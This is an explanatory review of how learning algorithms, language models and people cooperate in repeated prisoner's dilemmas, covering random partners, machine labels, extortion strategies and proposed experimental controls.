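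## How do learning algorithms and language models play against random partners?

People react to a partner's moves and to what they think the partner meant, whereas a simple learning algorithm uses only moves and points. Against a coin-tossing partner, it learns to defect. Language models are harder to predict, partly because their training text includes a lot about tit-for-tat. Some defect against random partners, but it is less clear that they do so because the partner ignores their moves.

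### What Q-learning learns from a coin-tosser

Q-learning is a way for a program to find out by trial and error what each action is worth. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. If it remembers only the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma, there are four situations, one for each outcome of that round. Each entry estimates the points that an action will bring from now on, with later rounds discounted by δ, which does the same job as the continuation probability. After each round the program updates one entry, the one for what it just did:

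new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (points received + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest round gets. The program usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks at random to keep learning about both.

Suppose that δ is 0.9 and the partner tosses a coin. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting earns 3 points on average and cooperating earns 1.5. Whichever the program does, the future is worth the same, because the coin takes no notice. That future is worth 30 points at the start of the next round, or 27 after discounting. The estimates therefore approach 30 for defecting and 28.5 for cooperating, a difference of 1.5 points in all four rows, and the difference would be 1.5 at any other value of δ too. (The estimates settle only if α shrinks gradually. With a fixed α they keep wobbling, and a few unlucky defections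 can put cooperation ahead for a while.)

Against tit-for-tat, the same update rule leads to a different table:

| Partner | Situation | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-tosser | Any | 28.5 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | Program cooperated last round | 30 | 29.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | Program defected last round | 27 | 25.3 |

The program can move from constant defection, which is worth 10 points against tit-for-tat, to constant cooperation. If it cooperates once at random, it earns nothing in that round, but the partner cooperates in the next round and the program can earn 5 points by defecting. Once the table reflects this, cooperating after a defection is worth 12.6 points, so the program starts to alternate. Alternating raises the value of having just cooperated to 26.3 points. Cooperating a second time in a row is then worth 26.7 points, so the program moves on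 to constant cooperation. The table has no entry for the partner's willingness to reciprocate, which affects the program only through the situations that each action leads to.

### When both players are learning

Learning programs often face partners who are learning too. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper from Düsseldorf, compared pairs of Q-learning programs with pairs of people. In each round, a player earned 50 for defecting alone, 25 for joint defection, 12 for cooperating alone, and 32, 40 or 48 for joint cooperation. The study combined the three rewards for joint cooperation with four probabilities, from 0.5 to 0.95, that the game would continue for another round. Each pair of programs trained until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds. The human data came from earlier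 experiments and 240 new participants.

With standard settings for the algorithm, people cooperated more than the programs in all 12 versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. In one version, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the programs 0.35%. Programs that explored far more cooperated more than people, by two to four percentage points, but only when the continuation probability was 0.95 and joint cooperation paid at least 40.

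The programs also cooperated using different strategies from people. Where cooperation was most rewarding, people mostly used tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The programs sometimes learned tit-for-tat, but more often they learned win-stay, lose-shift or a strategy that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two programs using it alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection. When the programs changed partners within groups of ten, this strategy disappeared and cooperation fell further. Most of the remaining cooperation relied on grim trigger.

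None of these programs played a random partner for a whole game, but all of them did at the start. The exploration rate begins at 100% and then declines, so both programs choose at random in the first rounds. Against a random partner in this game, defecting earns 37.5 on average and cooperating earns between 22 and 30. Each program therefore first learns that defecting earns more, and has to unlearn this later if its partner becomes responsive. This may partly explain why the programs cooperate so little. It would fit the finding that more exploration reduced cooperation except where the game most favoured cooperation, although the study did not test this explanation.

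### What a language model would have to do

In each round, researchers give a language model the rules and a record of earlier rounds, and it produces its next move. Its weights don't change during the game and it keeps no table of values, so any adaptation has to come from how it processes that record.

Against a partner that cooperates or defects by coin toss, a model that copies its partner will cooperate about half the time, usually in the round after the partner did, while a model that adapts will defect more often as it gathers evidence that its moves don't affect the partner's. But defection against a random partner isn't enough to show adaptation, because a model that defects against everybody would also get the best possible expected score. The model must also keep cooperating with a partner who reciprocates, and few studies report both results.

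### Experiments with earlier models

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran the most direct test in *Nicer Than Humans*. They had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against random partners whose chance of cooperating ranged from 0 to 1, with 100 games at each level. The prompt explained the payoffs, told the model to get as many points as possible in the long run, and listed the last ten rounds. They also quizzed the models on the rules and the history of play, and the models answered most questions with at least 80% accuracy.

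Defection was the best reply to every one of these partners. The three models did the following:

| Model | Partner usually defects | Partner usually cooperates | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Almost never cooperates | Switches to cooperation once the partner's rate passes 60 to 70% | Cooperates |
| Llama 3 | Rarely cooperates | Cooperates in under 30% of rounds | Cooperates almost always |
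| GPT-3.5 | Cooperates in 20 to 40% of rounds | Cooperates more as the partner does | Cooperates often, but not always |

None of the models simply copied its partner's moves. A copier would cooperate as often as its partner, but Llama 2 almost never cooperated until its partner did so more than 40% of the time, and its cooperation rose steeply at higher rates. Such a threshold makes sense in a stag hunt, where the best move depends on how likely the partner is to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, it loses points against the partners who cooperate most.

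Llama 3 came closest to the best reply, but it may have done so without estimating whether its partners responded to its moves. Fontana and colleagues found that its play was best described by grim trigger, which needs no such estimate. A grim-trigger player would cooperate in about 10% of rounds with a partner who cooperates 90% of the time, and in every round with one who always cooperates, which matches Llama 3's play well. The study didn't include a tit-for-tat partner, which could have shown whether Llama 3 was following grim trigger or estimating responsiveness.

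The length of the record Llama 2 saw also mattered. Against a partner who always defected, it began to defect within 5 to 10 rounds. But when it could see the full history, it gradually returned to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. The main experiment therefore showed it only ten rounds. However, a ten-round record gives little information about responsiveness. If a player cooperates in half of those rounds, the apparent responsiveness of a coin-tosser has a standard deviation of about 0.33.

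*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games. The prompt called the two moves F and J rather than "cooperate" and "defect". No partner played randomly, but one defected in the first round and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, which the paper describes as unforgiving.

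Continuing to defect was also the best reply, because that partner would have kept cooperating in any case. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance exactly what the partner would do, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it returned to cooperation in round 3 and earned less. The experiment can't distinguish retaliation from exploitation of a partner who doesn't respond. The researchers would have needed a second partner who also defected once but then reciprocated.

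Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had language models play against 240 classic strategies. The prompt named the game, and games lasted 50 rounds or ended with probability 0.05 after each round. The models did about as well as the best classic strategies or better. But the results combine many kinds of partner, so they don't show how the models played against a random one. A second experiment, in which the partner changed strategy partway through, had only ten human participants. According to the paper's introduction, people adapted faster than the models in this experiment, but its table of results shows the opposite.

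### Experiments from 2026

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models played 38 games, most of them for ten rounds, with neutral letters as labels and the number of rounds stated. In the games about cooperation, their partners included tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a program that chose at random with equal odds. These are some of the cooperation rates, averaged over all partners:

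| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to tit-for-tat. If it applied these rates to a coin-tosser, it would cooperate in about 49% of rounds and fail the test by copying its partner. But the rates are averages over many partners, and might be quite different with the random partner alone. There is also little data on this, because the most advanced models played each partner only once in each game.

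The last round is an indirect version of the same test. A player who knows the game is about to end can't influence any later move, so even a tit-for-tat partner is no more responsive than a coin. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10. Gemini's play evidently depended much more than Claude's on whether its moves could still influence its partner.

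*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) reports results for random and tit-for-tat partners separately. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. It played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five partners. The prompt included Axelrod's payoffs, a 70% chance of another round, the record of the last ten rounds, and an instruction to think step by step about the opponent and the model's own long-run interest. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and measured how likely the model was to defect and which of the five partners it would name as its opponent.

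| Partner | Defection before reasoning | Defection after reasoning | Partner correctly identified after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32% | 87% | 26% |
| Tit-for-tat | 29% | 65% | 51% |
| Always cooperate | 27% | 83% | 88% |
| Always defect | 34% | 94% | 96% |

Defection against the random partner rose from 75% in the first ten rounds of a game to 93% in the last ten. Most of this rise seems to come from a general drift toward defection, rather than from the model learning that its moves have no effect. The model rarely identified the partner as random, and its defection against tit-for-tat also rose, from 55% to 73%. That lost it points, because with a 70% chance of another round, constant cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 10 points on average and constant defection 7.3. The model did defect more against the random partner than against tit-for-tat, which suggests that the record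 of earlier moves had some influence.

The model's own defections contributed to its errors about tit-for-tat. When it defected, the partner retaliated, and after ten rounds of joint defection the visible record was the same as for a partner who always defects. That record gave the model no reason to cooperate, and only cooperating would have shown that the partner would cooperate in return. In 94.6% of the rounds where its final answer about tit-for-tat was wrong, the model had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe this as committing too early to a mistaken belief.

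This is one model, and far from the most capable. The larger models in Affonso's study might do much better with the same partners.

### Recall, wording and agreeableness

A model may cooperate because it recognises the game and repeats well-known advice about it. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by flipping the payoff table, so that the usual advice no longer fitted the game. With the normal payoffs, GPT-4o always opened with cooperation. With the flipped payoffs, it opened with defection 70% of the time if it answered immediately, but only 35% of the time if it reasoned first. In its reasoning, GPT-4o identified the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma, although the prompt hadn't named it. Mistral-Nemo cited tit-for-tat and opened with cooperation under both payoff tables.

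Neutral labels such as F and J therefore may not prevent recall. But recall explains opening moves better than later ones. The literature on Axelrod's tournaments also includes advice to give up on RANDOM, so a model could defect against a coin-tosser because it remembers that advice.

Small changes in a prompt's format can have large effects too. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, told four models to maximise their long-term payoff and look for exploitable patterns. They varied only whether these instructions were written as sentences, a bulleted list or a table. When GPT-5.2 played ten rounds against a copy of itself, it cooperated 98.2% of the time with the sentences and 23.0% with the list. Against four fixed partners, one of them random, the same change moved its cooperation rate by 27 percentage points on average. In games against their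 own copies, Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as sensitive to the format as GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek v3.2 was much less sensitive.

A result from a single prompt is thus weak evidence about how a model treats random partners in general. Playing against a coin-tosser makes mistakes easier to identify, because the best reply is the same however the instructions are worded. If a model defects under one wording and cooperates under another, at least one choice is a mistake. But when two copies of a model play each other, rates of 98% and 23% could both be reasonable, depending on what the other copy does.

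Developers also train language models to be helpful and considerate, and that training might carry over into games. Affonso found that cooperation rates depended more on the developer than on the model's size or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four most advanced models in the study had rates between 69.0% and 71.5%, while OpenAI's ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%. Affonso attributes the pattern to training, but the study compared finished models and did not vary their training.

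A trained disposition to be agreeable could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperates in the last round. But it can't easily explain why the model cooperates only 4.5% of the time after its partner defects, since an agreeable player would forgive more defections. Against a partner that chooses by coin toss, an agreeable model would cooperate in well over half of the rounds, while a model that had learned to reciprocate would cooperate in about half.

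### Random partners as a control

Melting Pot, an evaluation suite that Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, tests learning programs in small simulated worlds with partners that they haven't met in training and that no longer learn. It scores the programs by their average reward. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, some partners mostly cooperate, some mostly defect and others retaliate like tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

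A program can score well with the retaliating partners without detecting their retaliation, because an unconditional cooperator and a reciprocator both earn 3 points a round with tit-for-tat. Adding a random partner would distinguish the two, and would work best if that partner cooperated as often as the tit-for-tat partner it is compared with. One way to match the rates is to record a tit-for-tat partner's moves in one game and replay them in another. The replayed moves have the same cooperation rate and streaks, but they don't depend on what the program does.

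The replay has to differ from a live partner in a way the program can observe. If the program cooperates throughout both games, it will see only cooperation in both. The tester could solve this by reversing, say, one in ten of the program's moves at random. A live tit-for-tat partner would retaliate after a reversed move, but the recording would not.

The scores also need to be read together. Always defecting does best against a coin-tosser but badly against tit-for-tat, and copying the partner's last move does the reverse. A program that told the partners apart could do well with both, but so could grim trigger, which doesn't adapt to its partner. The suite would therefore also need a reciprocator that occasionally defects by mistake. Grim trigger would stop cooperating with it after the first mistake, while a program that had learned how it responds would keep cooperating.

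## How should cooperation between people and automated agents be modelled?

People who play with an automated agent, meaning any program that makes its own moves, react to those moves and the points at stake, but also to what they think the program is and who gets its winnings. A model of how people cooperate with such an agent needs at least four parts: how responsive the agent is, how responsive the person believes it is, how much the person cares about whoever receives the agent's points, and how the agent's rule changes, if at all, as it gains experience.

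### Combining the parts

Suppose a player who cooperates loses *c* and the partner gains *b*. The person estimates the agent's responsiveness as *r̂*. They value each of their own points at 1 and each point that goes to the recipient of the agent's winnings at *w*.

By cooperating now, the person loses *c* and gives the recipient *b*, which is worth *wb* to the person. If there is another round, the person expects the agent to be more likely to cooperate in it, by *r̂*. The agent's cooperation would bring the person *b* and take *c* from the recipient. The person therefore cooperates if

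*wb* + δ*r̂*(*b* − *wc*) > *c*.

If the person cares only about their own points, *w* is zero and this becomes the earlier threshold, with believed responsiveness in place of actual responsiveness. The formula doesn't include the actual value, *r*, but *r* affects what the person earns, and that experience may eventually correct their belief.

Suppose again that *c* is 1, *b* is 3 and δ is 0.9. To cooperate, a person with no concern for the recipient needs an *r̂* above 0.37, and a person who knows that the agent ignores them needs a *w* above 1/3. If *w* and *r̂* are both 0.2, neither is enough alone, but together they bring the left side to 1.10 and the person cooperates.

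### An agent that is either random or tit-for-tat

Now suppose the agent either tosses a coin or plays tit-for-tat, and the person thinks the chance of tit-for-tat is *m*. The responsiveness that the person expects is then also *m*, since it is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for the coin-tosser. Here are three people who all cooperate:

| Reason for cooperating | Actual agent | *m* | *w* | Expected value of cooperating once | Actual effect on own points |
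|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound calculation | Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | 0 | +1.43 | +1.70 |
| False belief | Coin-tosser | 0.9 | 0 | +1.43 | −1 |
| Concern for the agent's owner | Coin-tosser | 0 | 0.5 | +0.50 | −1 |

As long as their beliefs and concerns stay the same, all three cooperate in every round. No one could tell them apart by their moves alone, although only the first gains points by cooperating. The second gives up points by mistake, and the third does so knowingly.

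A careful player would soon drop the false belief, because cooperating until the agent first defects would quickly reveal that it chooses at random. With these payoffs, cooperating until that first defection and then defecting for the rest of the game beats constant defection if *m* is above 10%. A cooperative first move is therefore very weak evidence of what a person believes.

Cooperation in later rounds is more informative, but people don't always play carefully. After about 20 rounds, most of the participants in Sakaiya and colleagues' brain-scanning study still thought that the random computer had responded to them.

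### Who gets the agent's points?

Most experiments don't control for how much the person cares about whoever receives the machine's earnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, checked the instructions of 160 studies with machine partners and found that 132 didn't specify what happened to those earnings.

They then varied this in an experiment with 899 decision makers in the United States. Each person made 30 choices between a division of money that favoured themselves and one that was better for the other side. Some people's partners had no move to make, and the others' partners had already moved, so nobody could influence a later move. These are the shares of choices that favoured the other side:

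| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 30% |
| Machine | An uninvolved person | 24% |
| Machine | The programmer | 24% |
| Machine | The instructions didn't say | 14% |
| Machine | The machine "kept" it | 13% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9% |

Most of the difference in how people treated human and machine partners came from whether a human got the money. A smaller difference remained even when a human did get it, perhaps because the recipient felt more distant. People who weren't told where the money went gave about as little as those who knew that it stayed with the machine. Von Schenk and colleagues compared participants' answers with a separate survey and concluded that people form convenient beliefs about who gets the money, which makes it easier to be selfish.

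Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, separated concern from belief by asking people what they expected their partner to do. In their Trust game, the first player can stop, leaving both with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. The researchers also used one-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt:

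| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player: expected cooperation | 79% | 83% |
| Trust, second player: cooperated | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: expected cooperation | 59% | 52% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 49% | 36% |
| Stag hunt: expected cooperation | 78% | 79% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 86% | 80% |

Second players in the Trust game trusted the AI as much as they trusted humans but took advantage of it far more often. A second player who cooperates loses 30 points and gives the partner 70, so in the model cooperation requires a *w* above 0.43. By that measure, three quarters of people cared enough about a cooperative human to cooperate, compared with only a third for a cooperative AI.

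A wish to outscore the AI doesn't explain this. In the stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns fewer points than by cooperating, and people cooperated with the AI almost as often as with humans. In the Trust game, first players could also gain by cooperating, and they trusted the AI as often as they trusted humans.

In a follow-up, some participants learned that the AI was earning money for an institution, but second players in the Trust game still exploited it. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that helping an institution is not the same as helping a particular person. Von Schenk and colleagues' results suggest that a named human recipient would have made more difference.

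Concern for a machine also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, 56% of second players cooperated with the AI and 66% with a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were 42% and 41%. People who had exploited the AI rated their guilt, on a scale from 0 to 6, at 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The Japanese samples are too small to rule out a modest preference for humans, but the gap between cooperation with humans and with the AI in the Trust game was clearly smaller in Japan than in the United States.

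The AI in these games was a random partner that cooperated with a fixed probability, equal to the rate at which people in the same role had cooperated. The instructions said that its developers wanted it to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, so participants had reason to think it did more than choose at random.

### Changing the label but not the agent

A person's concern and beliefs can both change when they learn that their partner is a machine. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a learning program called S++. About half of each group received false information about which kind of partner they had.

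The program got slightly more cooperation from participants than people did, in 46% of rounds compared with 41%. But participants who thought their partner was a program cooperated about ten percentage points less, which more than cancelled this advantage. The label made no clear difference in the first round. In the second and third rounds, participants cooperated less with a supposed program even when the partner had made the same moves, and the gap lasted for all 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 people that players do better when they treat the program like a human, but this had almost no effect. Stronger measures may help, since Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) report in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* that rewards and punishments reduce the bias against supposed machines.

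De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, found that small cues can change the effect of labelling a partner as human or machine. They had 945 people in Japan and the United States play 20 rounds with a partner shown as a face on a screen. Participants thought the partner was either another participant or a machine, but it was always a script that defected in the first round and then played tit-for-tat. Participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with supposed humans and 34% with supposed machines when the face looked foreign to them, but there was no difference between the two when it looked as if it came from their own country.

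The face's expressions had a larger effect. Cooperative faces showed joy after joint cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant, and competitive faces showed the reverse. People cooperated in about 45% of rounds with the cooperative faces and 29% with the competitive ones. Machines with a foreign face and cooperative expressions got about as much cooperation as humans did.

The script followed the same rule throughout, so its responsiveness was always 1. The expressions may have changed what participants expected the partner to do, since a person who was pleased to have exploited someone would probably do it again. The expressions may also have made the partner seem more or less deserving. The cooperation rates can't separate these two effects.

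*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) provides stronger evidence that beliefs matter. In its experiment, 234 people played repeated games with GPT-5.2 or another person, with payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 and a continuation probability of 0.8. Without chat, GPT-5.2 played almost exactly tit-for-tat, but an estimated 40% of people always defected against it. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 105 points on average, while always cooperating earns 150.

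The people who defected against GPT-5.2 chose reasonably if they thought it might not respond to their moves. Against a partner that decides by coin toss, always defecting earns 135 points and always cooperating earns 75. If the partner could be either a coin-tosser or a tit-for-tat player, always defecting is the better of these two plans unless the chance of tit-for-tat is above 57%.

One written conversation with GPT-5.2 before each game raised people's cooperation from 49% to 84%. GPT-5.2 almost always opened with cooperation, with or without the chat, so the change came from the people. In its messages, GPT-5.2 often stated a rule such as tit-for-tat, which would have raised *r̂*. Talking may also have made people friendlier toward it, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase. With chat before every round, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with GPT-5.2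 than with another person, so labelling a partner as a machine doesn't always reduce cooperation.

### When extortion paid

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found a case in which the machine label raised cooperation. They paired each of 256 students with one of two programs and used Axelrod's payoffs. The extortionate program always defected after the student defected. After the student cooperated, the program cooperated 69% of the time if it had cooperated in the previous round and 54% if it had defected.

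With these probabilities, the program's average gain over 1 point, the score for joint defection, is three times the student's, however the student plays. A student who always cooperates averages 1.91 points to the program's 3.73, while one who always defects gets only 1. Cooperating therefore earns the student the most points, even though the program gains far more from it.

The generous program always returned cooperation and left some defections unpunished. The experiment also varied the length of the game (60 or 500 rounds) and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. In long games where they knew, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally with both, in 68% and 65% of rounds. In short games where they knew, the programs earned about the same, and in games where they didn't know, the generous program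 earned more.

The extortionate program was better than the generous one only for whoever received its points. The fixed relations between the scores imply that students earned about 1.65 points a round against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one. The two players together also earned less with extortion, about 4.6 points a round instead of 5.0.

In the model, refusing to cooperate with an extortionist requires a negative *w*. A student who would give up one point to take three from the partner has a *w* of −1/3 and is indifferent between always cooperating and always defecting. Anyone more resentful should defect. People may well resent a greedy person this much but not a greedy program, which fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. This would also explain why a machine label helps some agents and hurts others.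 If people care less about a machine's points in either direction, they feel less goodwill toward a kind machine than toward a kind person, and less resentment toward a greedy machine than toward a greedy person.

The length of the game matters because people need time to understand a program that randomizes. In the long games where students knew they were playing a computer, their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

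### Agents that adapt

Unlike Wang and colleagues' programs, S++ changed its rules. It keeps an aspiration level, its threshold for a satisfactory payoff, which begins at 3 points, the reward for joint cooperation. When it earns less than this level, it lowers the level and tries other strategies. The lower the level, the less likely it is to try for joint cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that the level fell further when people knew that S++ was a program. A person who cooperates less because of a low opinion of machines can therefore make the machine less cooperative, which will then seem to confirm the opinion.

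A move can affect how a learning agent plays well beyond the next round. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated players who adjusted their strategies between games. A selfish learner tried a slightly different strategy and kept it only if it would earn more against the current opponent. When a cooperating player gave up 1 point and the partner gained 2, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating with each other.

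When one of the two players instead aimed for a high joint total while the scores were close, and for equal scores when they were not, most pairs ended up cooperating. This player cooperated conditionally, which made cooperation the selfish player's best reply. The selfish player therefore learned to cooperate, whereas unconditional cooperation would have taught it to defect.

A person facing a selfish learning agent therefore has more reason to reciprocate than the formula above implies, because the formula counts only the agent's next move. But the simulated players could try thousands of small changes, and few people would play long enough for such a slow learner to adapt. An agent that adjusts only between games may also seem unresponsive during a game.

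### A game in which some randomness helps

Random moves usually make an agent a worse partner in the prisoner's dilemma, because they make it less responsive. But Shirado and Christakis (2017) found in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* that a little randomness can help in a different kind of game.

In one experiment, 4,000 people played a game in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Players chose one of three colours, could change it at any time, and saw only the colours of their direct neighbours. Each group had five minutes to get to a point where no two neighbours had the same colour. Everyone's pay depended on how long their group took.

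A group can get stuck when each player makes only changes that reduce the conflicts with their own neighbours. A line of four players with two colours is enough to illustrate this:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Green | Purple | Purple | Green |
| Player 1 changes at random | Purple | Purple | Purple | Green |
| Player 2 responds | Purple | Green | Purple | Green |

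Players 2 and 3 clash at first, but switching would make either of them clash with their other neighbour. Player 1's random change briefly makes things worse, but it gives player 2 a reason to switch, which solves the whole problem.

In most of the networks, programs took three of the positions. They usually chose the colour that reduced their own conflicts, but some picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. When programs that picked at random 10% of the time held the best-connected positions, the median time to a solution was 103 seconds, compared with 232 seconds for all-human groups. Groups with these programs solved 85% of games in time, compared with 67% for all-human groups. The people next to these programs also began to make more unusual choices, which helped to resolve conflicts elsewhere. A further experiment with 340 people found similar benefits when players knew about the programs.

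Only one of the nine combinations of randomness and position clearly beat the all-human groups, so the true improvement may be smaller than the measured one. Programs with no randomness left groups stuck for longer, and those with 30% randomness created too many new conflicts. The successful programs responded to their neighbours nine times out of ten, so they were very different from a partner that chooses at random.

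In the colour game, everyone does best when the game finishes sooner, and nobody can gain at another player's expense. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, players aren't tempted to defect, so reciprocity isn't needed to deter them. The game is difficult because players can't see the whole network. Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, compares the game with the stag hunt, where a player who tries for the best joint outcome risks getting nothing. He suggests adding similar private incentives to the colour game, since real workers and firms may refuse to give up a good local arrangement for the sake of the group.

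### Is tit-for-tat a good default model?

Tit-for-tat is an appealing default model because it has no parameters to estimate and makes a clear prediction about every move. People tend to return both cooperation and defection, and tit-for-tat describes GPT-5.2 well. It is also a fairly safe first guess about an unknown partner.

As a model of people, tit-for-tat leaves out too much. It ignores what a person believes about the partner and who gets the partner's points, so it predicts the same behaviour toward a human and a machine that make the same moves. It also predicts that second players in the Trust game would always return cooperation, but two thirds of the Americans who faced an AI did not. A designer who relied on this model might build a machine that always cooperates, without expecting people to exploit it.

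In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy among people who chatted with another person before every round, at an estimated 40%. Among those who chatted with GPT-5.2 instead, the estimated share playing tit-for-tat was zero, and 40% seemed to cooperate unconditionally. Anwar and Georgalos warn against taking these estimates literally. Only 16% of the rounds in the GPT-5.2 chat condition came after a defection, and in the other rounds tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation lead to the same move.

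Tit-for-tat isn't a reliable model of machines either. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares people and several language models with fixed and shuffled partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with shuffled ones, as one would expect if they cooperate partly for the sake of future rounds. Most of the models stayed highly cooperative in both conditions, and Qwen cooperated in every round. A person who assumed Qwen was playing tit-for-tat would keep cooperating with it and so never learn whether it would retaliate.

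A more flexible default describes a player by the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. McAvoy and colleagues use this form, and the strategies in this section fit it easily. The last row gives the averages for experienced players from Backhaus and Breitmoser's pooled experiments:

| Player | Both cooperated | Only the player cooperated | Only the partner cooperated | Both defected |
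|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extortionate program | 0.69 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Generous program | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Experienced people | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

A modeller can start with the tit-for-tat row and revise its numbers as evidence comes in. These numbers fully describe an agent whose fixed rule depends only on the previous round. For a person, they summarize behaviour toward one kind of partner and may change with the label, the recipient or the person's beliefs. Predicting those changes also requires *r̂* and *w*.

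### Measurements that would choose between models

The most basic measurement is how often each side cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Very cooperative pairs defect too rarely to measure this, so an experimenter may have to make the agent defect in a few rounds chosen at random in advance.

Experiments usually measure beliefs by asking whether the partner will cooperate, as Karpus and colleagues did. That question suits a single round, but in a repeated game a person can expect a lot of cooperation from an agent and still think that it ignores what they do. It is better to ask how likely the agent is to cooperate after the person cooperates and after the person defects. The difference between the two answers, *r̂*, measures how responsive the person thinks the agent is. Comparing it with the agent's actual responsiveness identifies false beliefs. Because these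 questions might make people look for a pattern, some participants should get them only after the game.

Changing what people know about the agent would help to identify their motives:

| Reason for cooperating | After learning that the agent moves at random | After learning that nobody gets its points |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the agent responds | Stops | Continues |
| Concern for the recipient | Continues | Stops |
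| Confusion about the payoffs | Continues | Continues |

Experiments with people also need the random-partner control suggested for learning programs, with the same label, recipient and cooperation rate as the responsive agent. If people cooperate equally with both, the agent's responsiveness isn't sustaining their cooperation. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), thirty people each played 50 rounds with a language-model agent under three labels: a human, a rule-based program and a language model. Adding a random partner under each label would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the agent's responses.

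Finally, an experimenter can test whether adaptation matters by pairing some people with a learning agent and others with a copy that has stopped learning. Both agents would start with the same rule, so any difference in how people came to treat them would be due to what the first agent had learned.
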